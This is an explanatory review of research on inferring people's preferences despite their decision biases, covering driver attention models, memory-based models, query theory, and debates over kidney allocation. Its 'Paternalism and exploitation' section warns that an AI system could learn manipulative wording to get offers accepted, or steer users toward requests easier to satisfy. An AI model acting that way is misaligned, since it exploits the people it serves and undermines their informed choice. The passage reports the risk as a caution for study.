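Suppose attending to the ice would improve her expected result by 5 and add one object. Without any bias, she has a 98% chance of attending to it. If she has a bias of −10 against ice, perhaps because she learned to drive in a warm place, the chance falls to 0.2%. But if missing the ice would worsen her expected result by 40, she will almost certainly attend to it despite the bias.

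To infer these biases, the system looks for the values that make the driver's observed routes most likely. Banerjee and colleagues tested this on 1,000 simulated drivers in a simple grid world. The system recovered biases about ice and traffic cones well. It recovered biases about parked cars less accurately, because the penalty for hitting one is so large that even drivers biased against noticing parked cars usually notice them.

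They also tested whether a standard method could explain inattention as a preference. They simulated a driver who tended to overlook ice and let the standard method add a reward for driving on it. The resulting model drove more erratically and sometimes failed to reach the goal. It also mostly used one of two icy patches, although the simulated driver had crossed both about equally often. The researchers chose this situation to show that the standard method can fail, so the result is weak evidence of how often it does.

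In a more realistic simulator with ten traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo, 12 minutes of driving were enough to recover a simulated driver's biases. None of these tests involved human drivers. The method also assumes that the system already knows what the driver wants, which is what reward inference is supposed to find out. Banerjee and colleagues leave inferring biases and goals together to future work.

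### People who remember what an AI did before

*CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) builds remembered examples into a model of how people try to understand an AI system. Participants saw five features of a case, such as the alcohol and acidity of a wine, and guessed how the AI had classified it. Some also saw an explanation of how much each feature had mattered.

The researchers first asked 20 students to think aloud. Some recalled earlier cases that were similar on the features the explanation marked as important. Others added up the evidence for each answer. CoAX includes several such strategies, and most of them use stored cases:

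similarity = exp(−α × distance) × age^(−0.5),

where the distance covers only the features a person pays attention to, and a higher α makes distant cases count for less. An equally similar case from four time steps ago therefore counts half as much as one from a single step ago. The probability of an answer is its share of the total similarity, as in the generalized context model.

In a test with 335 other people, CoAX fitted their answers better than three standard machine learning methods did. When there was no explanation, it typically gave a person's real answer a probability of 63%, compared with 56% for the best of the other methods. When the explanation showed the importance of each feature, the figures were 68% and 55%.

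The comparison favours CoAX somewhat, because the researchers chose its strategy and settings to fit each person's answers. When the explanation also showed which answer each feature supported, CoAX again fitted best, but a small neural network did better on a score that penalises extra parameters. Participants in that condition could add up the evidence shown, so they had little need to rely on memory.

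### Learning the process from data

Designers can have a neural network learn a person's decision process instead of choosing one themselves. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a network to predict a person's moves from a map and a reward function. Once the network has learned how someone turns rewards into moves, the system can infer the rewards from her moves.

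Behaviour alone can't separate wants from mistakes, so the system needs a further assumption. In one version, Shah and colleagues first showed the network tasks with known rewards. In another, they started it off as a nearly perfect planner and then adjusted it. When they did neither, a system that acted on the rewards the network inferred earned about as much as one that did nothing.

A test of the method used 8,000 demonstrations from simulated people with different biases. A system that had first learned from tasks with known rewards earned 89.5% of the maximum reward on average. Systems built on the same kind of network earned 79.7% if they assumed noisy rationality and 67.0% if they assumed perfect choices.

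However, the network planned only approximately. When the simulated person planned perfectly, the learned model earned 86.9%, while an exact planner earned 98.1%. The exact planner also did better for some biased people, earning 96% for those who naively gave in to temptation, compared with 91% for the learned model. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning the bias. That seems too pessimistic, because the exact planner earned only 71.9% on average in their full results, which cover all the simulated people, including those with random errors. Networks have improved much since 2019, but a better network would still need known rewards or an assumption about how well people choose.

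Later hybrid models keep part of a psychological theory and learn the rest from data. *Towards Neural Network based Cognitive Models of Dynamic Decision-Making by Humans* (Chen, Chirra and colleagues, 2024) starts from instance-based learning, a theory that people choose by retrieving similar past cases. One of its models stores each person's past cases but replaces the fixed retrieval formula with a neural network that learns how much each case matters. Another, based on the language model Llama 2, takes the cases as text input.

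The researchers used these models to predict how 297 people would each classify 60 emails as genuine or fraudulent, and whether other people would continue an attack in a hacking game. With plenty of training data, both models predicted individual decisions better than the fixed formula, and the language model did best. Both did worse when trained on only the first ten emails each person saw. In that test, every model except the fixed formula became less accurate on the last ten emails, which came from a different mix.

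The network that learns how much each case matters also shows which past emails influenced a prediction. As in the original theory, it gave more weight to emails that shared warning signs with the new one. These weights don't establish that the person remembered those emails, and the models only predict her answers. Centaur, which learned from millions of choices, also only predicts what people choose, which limits its use as a guide to what they want.

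### Remembered cases are largely missing from reward inference

Researchers seem to have rarely used exemplar models in reward inference, despite the evidence that people sometimes decide by remembered cases. CoAX and the models of Chen and colleagues use stored cases to predict people's answers, but don't infer a reward function.

Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues (2025), in *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices*, come closer. Their system chooses an insurance plan for a client with a given tolerance for risk. For each available plan, it looks up similar past choices and takes a weighted average of their risk tolerances. If the closest three have tolerances of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, and weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, the estimate for the plan is 0.7. The system then picks the plan whose estimate is closest to the client's tolerance. It did about as well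 as prompted language models for three invented clients. But the AI system consults the stored cases itself, without assuming that the client does. It is also given the client's tolerance instead of inferring it from her behaviour.

A reward-inference system based on exemplars would need a record of what a person has experienced. Most of the students in Haifa who pressed buttons to learn about the 10% chance of 32 points never saw the 32. A system with a record of their button presses would not treat those students' choices as evidence of how much they value 32 points. A noisy-rationality model that assumes they knew the odds would treat every refusal as evidence that they disliked the gamble.

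Such a record is easy to keep in a laboratory but hard to get elsewhere. A system that watches a commuter for a week hasn't seen the late trains she remembers from last winter. It would also have to estimate what she wants, which cases she finds similar, and how many she recalls. An online shop or a driving assistant that has served the same person for years might know enough to try.

### Evidence besides the choices

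Response times can help separate careful people with mild preferences from hasty people with strong ones, even when their choices look the same. In drift-diffusion models, a person gathers noisy evidence until it favours one option by a certain margin. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 over one second. A careful woman with a mild preference, whose margin is 2 and whose evidence drifts towards the better option by 0.5 a second, picks that option 88% of the time and takes 3 seconds on average. A hasty woman with a stronger preference, whose margin is 0.5 and whose drift is 2 a second, also picks it 88% of the time but takes 0.2 seconds on average.

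Cousins and colleagues found that response times didn't help them predict choices about kidneys. A drift-diffusion model, which uses response times, was right 89% of the time in the first study and 88% in the second, slightly below their own model. However, this test measured only how accurately the models predicted choices, so it can't show whether response times reveal the strength of a preference. People may also respond slowly for other reasons, such as having a long description to read.

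A 2024 method by Shivam Singhal and colleagues adjusts β using signals such as clicks and time spent. Horter and colleagues object that such methods evaluate the situation as a whole and so also discount annotators who avoid the bias.

Gaze shows what a person had the chance to consider. If a driver never looked towards the ice, her route isn't good evidence that she likes ice. Even if she did look, she may have ignored it when planning. The experiment with job candidates suggests that gaze may also help to show when someone is deciding from memory.

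People can also say how they decided. Cousins and colleagues learned from interviews that some people consider only whether a patient has any dependents, and the think-aloud study supplied the strategies in CoAX. Stated reasons are less reliable as a record of every decision. One student in the think-aloud study relied on the explanations at first but lost confidence in them when they led to wrong answers, so a single description would have missed the change. The safest way to use a stated rule is to test a prediction derived from it. For example, someone who says that the number of dependents doesn't matter should choose a patient with one dependent about as often as an otherwise similar patient with three.

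One well-chosen question can sometimes reveal preferences that many ordinary choices don't. Weights of 4, 2 and 1 explain the renter's choices between ordinary flats just as well as weights of 100, 10 and 1. To distinguish between them, the system could ask her about the case where her employer may move. She would choose the flat with a balcony and a quiet street if its chance of being near work is above 25% under the first set of weights, or above 89% under the second. Her answer is useful only if she considers the probability, so the question has to make it hard to overlook.

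Simple questions also suit people who make many errors. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* found in simulations that demonstrations were more informative than comparisons for highly rational people, but less so for erratic ones. Someone demonstrating a route can choose from many that reveal little about what she wants, while a well-chosen comparison offers only two routes, and either choice can be informative.

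### Which approach suits which problem

| Approach | Data it used | In new situations | Can a person check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| β fitted to each kind of feedback | About 20 calibration answers for each kind | Works for some biases, but not for optimism | Only as a measure of reliability |
| β set for each comparison | Many comparisons and a capable judge | Depends on whether the judge recognises the bias | Yes, one verdict at a time |
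| Two-stage model | One person's choices between pairs | Should work if she edits features the same way | Yes, through the curves, though nobody has tested this |
| Attention model | 12 minutes of driving, with known rewards | Should work if the same biases apply | Yes, as a bias for each kind of object |
| Learned planner | 8,000 demonstrations | Assumes that people plan the same way in similar tasks | No |
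| Learned use of past cases | Decisions by hundreds of people | Lost accuracy when the emails changed | Partly, through the cases it weights most |

With only a few dozen answers from a person, a designer can do little more than measure β, preferably with some tasks where the person's goal is known. A flexible model would too easily fit chance answers as if they were habits. With thousands of choices, a learned model can show how predictable people are and where a simpler model goes wrong, which is useful even if the designer leaves the learned model out of the final system.

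An explicit decision process has an advantage when the system will face situations unlike those in the data, but only if it is the right process, so it needs testing on such situations first. Accurate prediction may be enough for a film recommender, because users will soon notice bad suggestions. Nobody can look up the right answer to who should get a kidney, so a model whose curves people can inspect and correct would be worth having there even if it predicted no better than logistic regression.

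## Should AI correct people's shortcuts or respect them

A designer can see how someone chooses between kidney patients from a curve that levels off after the first dependent, but not whether she would defend choosing that way. Suppose a woman treats having several dependents the same as having one. Patient A has one dependent and would gain 12 years of life from a transplant, while patient B has three and would gain 10. Both have dependents, so she goes by the years and picks A. An AI system that treats her rule as a shortcut might assume that she really values each dependent as much as four years of life. It would score A at 12 + 4 = 16 and B at 10 + 12 = 22, and give the kidney to B.

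She may have skipped the counting to make a hard choice easier, and would count if someone pointed this out. Or she may believe that a parent's death is a catastrophe for a family of any size. Her choices would be the same either way, so observing more of them wouldn't show which is true. A better model of her choices wouldn't show it either. The two-stage model of Cousins and colleagues can reproduce the rule, and a β that falls with bias can discount it, but someone first has to decide whether the rule is a bias.

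Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public about such choices. Three of them considered whether a patient had dependents, but not how many. One gave a reason while comparing one dependent with two, saying that "the suffering is enormous in both situations", but was unsure how to weigh one child's loss against two children's. Another participant seemed less attached to their rule. Unable to decide between a difficult pair of patients, they chose the one who would live longer.

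Researchers disagree about what an AI system should do with people's shortcuts. If the shortcuts hide people's true preferences, the system should work out those preferences and serve them. If people partly make up their preferences as they choose, from whatever comes to mind, there may be no hidden preferences to find. Others argue that the system should follow reasons and norms that people can endorse, and treat choices only as evidence of what those reasons and norms are.

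### Preferences behind the shortcuts

Most of the reward-inference methods described earlier assume that people have true preferences, and sometimes they plainly do. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes a game in which a child sees a tray with two treats and a tray with five, and gets the one she doesn't point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats, even though they understand that this leaves them with two. A system that relied only on their choices would conclude that they want fewer treats.

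With adults, a system could aim for informed preferences, or what people would want if they knew more and thought longer. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, consider this a partial solution. They suggest modelling people as making good use of limited time and computation, so that a system can give more weight to choices made after longer thought. If the woman counts dependents when she has ten minutes but not when she has ten seconds, the system would give more weight to her slower choices.

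*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues, 2025) argues for relying on stated principles instead of observed behaviour, because people are better at defining rational principles than at following them. The principle that preferences shouldn't run in a circle would correct the renter's choices among her three flats. But no principle of consistency can correct the none-or-any rule, because the woman will never contradict herself if she gives five points for having any dependents and one point for each year of life. Anyone who calls her rule a mistake must already believe that the number of dependents matters.

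The hardest problem for the true-preference view is that thinking longer may not lead to a single answer. Four of the 20 people in the kidney interviews changed their minds about whether a feature mattered, two of them about dependents when the interviewer asked for their reasons. A defender can reply that the later view is the true one because the person had considered more. That is convincing when someone has learned a fact or noticed an oversight, but less so if a different question would have brought different reasons to mind.

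Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that people's values can change even when they haven't become better informed. Someone may stop wanting what she can't have, or choose a new way of life. Even with more information, the system wouldn't know whether to serve her old values or her new ones.

### Preferences made while choosing

According to query theory, people answer a hard question by asking themselves simpler ones in turn. In *Asymmetric Discounting in Intertemporal Choice*, Weber, Johnson and colleagues (2007) applied this to decisions about waiting for money. A person asks herself why she should take the money now and why she should wait, starting with the reasons for the option she already expects. Recalling those reasons makes it harder to recall reasons for the other option, so the option she considers first has an advantage.

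In the first experiment, some people expected a $50 gift certificate that day and could exchange it for a larger one in three months. Others expected $75 in three months and could exchange it for a smaller certificate that day. One participant would actually receive a certificate. People who expected the $50 that day thought earlier and more often of reasons to take the money now. Such reasons made up 39% of their thoughts, compared with 28% in the other group. They also valued later money less than the other group did.

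This could mean that people first decided and then listed thoughts to justify the decision, so Weber and colleagues controlled the order in a second experiment with 112 other people. Half listed their reasons in the order that people in their situation naturally used, and half in the opposite order. The table gives the average discount factor, which is the value today of $1 received in a year. The amounts in brackets, calculated from these averages, are what a person would need in three months to match $50 now.

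| Order of reasons | Expected the money now | Expected the money later |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.28 ($69) | 0.63 ($56) |
| Opposite | 0.41 ($62) | 0.48 ($60) |

With the opposite order, the remaining difference was small enough to be due to chance. Each of the four groups had at most about 30 people, but later studies had similar results. *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* (2025) found that changing the order of people's reasons reduced the effect of wording on choice from 0.92 standard deviations to 0.39. The order of recall seems to explain much of the effect, but not all.

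Choices about other people's lives show a similar pattern. In one problem about a disease outbreak, people choose between a certain outcome and a gamble, with the outcomes described either as lives saved or as deaths. *Risky choice frames shift the structure and emotional valence of internal arguments* (Wall, Crookes and colleagues, 2020) found that people who read about lives saved listed arguments for the certain option earlier and more often. When the researchers changed which arguments people listed first, the wording had less effect.

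*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2021) combined 146 experiments. Describing the same thing in positive or negative terms shifted moral judgements by half a standard deviation. With a shift of that size, a random person who read the version that draws higher ratings has about a 64% chance of giving a higher rating than a random person who read the other. Correcting for publication bias makes the effect smaller.

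The woman with the none-or-any rule may start counting dependents if she first thinks about why a third child's loss should count, or keep her rule if she first thinks about what any child loses, and she could be sincere either way.

But a theory that people make up their preferences also has to explain why so much stays the same. People in all four groups in the table typically wanted more than $50 to wait, so the order of reasons changed only how much more they wanted. Similarly, almost all participants in the kidney study said without prompting that race, gender and religion should play no part.

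Defenders of the theory can reply that they only claim people *partly* construct their preferences. Memories and lasting values supply the reasons, and the situation affects how much each one counts. This is a good reply, but it limits the theory to fairly close choices. Keswani and colleagues tested two close choices between patients, which they picked because many people in an earlier study had changed their answers when they saw the same pairs again. The 20 participants split 14 to 6 on one pair and 12 to 8 on the other. If an AI system tries to find someone's true preference between such patients, the answer it gets may only reflect how it asked.

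### Reasons and norms instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that a preference only ranks options and leaves out why someone prefers one to another. Sotala shows why this matters using an old principle of American law that landowners controlled the air above their land without limit. When aeroplanes arrived, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Someone who knew only that people preferred unlimited ownership couldn't have worked out that a limit would do landowners little harm and make air travel possible.

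Reasons can extend the woman's rule in the same way. If she cares about children losing a parent, a patient's grown-up son with a good job probably shouldn't count. Her choices won't reveal this if the descriptions give only the number of dependents. Some of the kidney participants said dependents mattered mainly when they were young.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should meet standards suited to its role, negotiated by everyone with a stake in the system, instead of aiming to satisfy preferences. They argue that companies that train language models on human feedback already do something like this, because annotators judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless rather than say what they personally want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still accept inferred rewards for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade price against quality.

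On this view, a system that allocates kidneys should follow criteria that a hospital could defend to its patients. The woman's choices would be evidence about which criteria people accept. A general-purpose assistant should act as a good human assistant would and admit when it is unsure what someone wants. When a choice is hard, it should help the person understand the choice without pretending to know which option is better.

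The main difficulty is that people disagree about norms too. Some participants in the kidney study wanted a patient's dependents to count because the transplant would help more people, while others thought this unfair to people without children. Whoever writes the standard has to take a side. Norms can also be oppressive, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge. The experiments on moral judgements suggest that wording also affects which norms people endorse.

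Supporters can answer that combining inferred preferences also means taking a side, but without giving a reason that anyone could challenge. Keswani and colleagues suggest citizens' assemblies, in which a selected group of people discuss an issue until they agree on a policy. The argument is strong for public decisions, such as who gets a kidney, but weaker for private ones, because a renter doesn't need anyone's agreement about how to choose a flat.

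### Paternalism and exploitation

A system that gives the kidney to patient B in the woman's name is paternalistic, because it replaces her judgement with a weight she never chose. Telling her that she misread the number of dependents is different, because she would almost certainly want to know. But a system that copies every shortcut can also do harm. It might turn a tie-breaker that someone used once into a policy for thousands of patients.

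A more careful system would tell her that she treats one dependent the same as three, and ask whether she means to. But it has to mention some reasons before others, and the order can affect her answer. Weber and colleagues hoped their findings would help designers make people less impulsive in decisions such as saving for retirement, but someone with other aims could use the same findings against people.

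Suppose a company owes its customers $50 each and would rather pay in three months. If they expect the money today and the company asks to delay it, they will want about $69, judging by the results in the table. If the company leads them to expect the later payment from the start and offers an earlier one, they may regard $56 in three months as equal to $50 now. The company could do this without saying anything false. An AI system trained to get offers accepted might discover such wording by trial and error, even if nobody at the company had heard of query theory.

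An assistant could also exploit its user's shortcuts while appearing to help. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that a system rewarded for carrying out requests has an incentive to steer people towards requests that are easier to satisfy. As one remedy, they discuss building systems with no preference about which request they receive, but they say it is unclear how to do this at scale. Better models of human choice don't remove the danger, because an accurate model of people's shortcuts is as useful for manipulating them as for helping them.

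### What the kidney participants wanted from AI

Of the 20 people Keswani and colleagues interviewed, 13 thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys and 17 urged caution. One worried that AI systems "don't think like me" and might therefore set different priorities. But the same participant had changed their view of dependents earlier in the interview, so a system that copied their first answer would have matched a view they no longer held.

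Others hoped that AI would not reason as they did. Three participants felt biased towards certain features, such as dependents because of their own experience as parents, and imagined that an AI could be more objective. One of the participants who considered only whether someone had dependents, not how many, wanted a computer to do "the cold math" so that they wouldn't have to feel guilty about the result. That participant would trust the computer if someone had programmed it to weigh the criteria fairly. Another was frightened by the idea of a decision without empathy, and several wanted a human to have the final say.

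These interviews took place in the first half of 2024 with people recruited online who knew the study was about AI, so the numbers are weak evidence about the public today. The interviews do show that copying a person's reasoning and earning her trust are different goals, because some people want a system to share their priorities and others want it to correct them.

### Showing people the rule they used

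The most direct test would be to show people their own rule and see whether they change their choices. A researcher could tell the woman that she ignores how many dependents a patient has, then offer her a pair in which one patient has one dependent and the other has five. Before choosing, half the participants would list reasons for counting dependents and the other half would list reasons against it. All of them would choose again a few weeks later.

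If most people started counting reasons, regardless of which ones they listed first, and still did so weeks later, the rule was probably a shortcut they reject. If they kept the rule and could say why, the system should treat it as their view. If their answers depended on which reasons they listed first, that would suggest they were forming the preference as they answered.

People might also change their choices only because they take the researcher's comment as criticism. To check for this, the researcher could describe to some participants a rule they hadn't used. If they defended that rule as readily as other people defended their own, their endorsement would mean little. The kidney interviews can't settle these questions, because each person compared only three pairs, and Keswani and colleagues didn't test whether changes of mind lasted.

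Giving the woman more time, or a computer to do the adding, would also help show whether she ignored the number only to save effort. But if her answer keeps changing with the order of the questions, asking her again won't help. A hospital would then need a rule that she and others could accept before they knew which patients it would favour.
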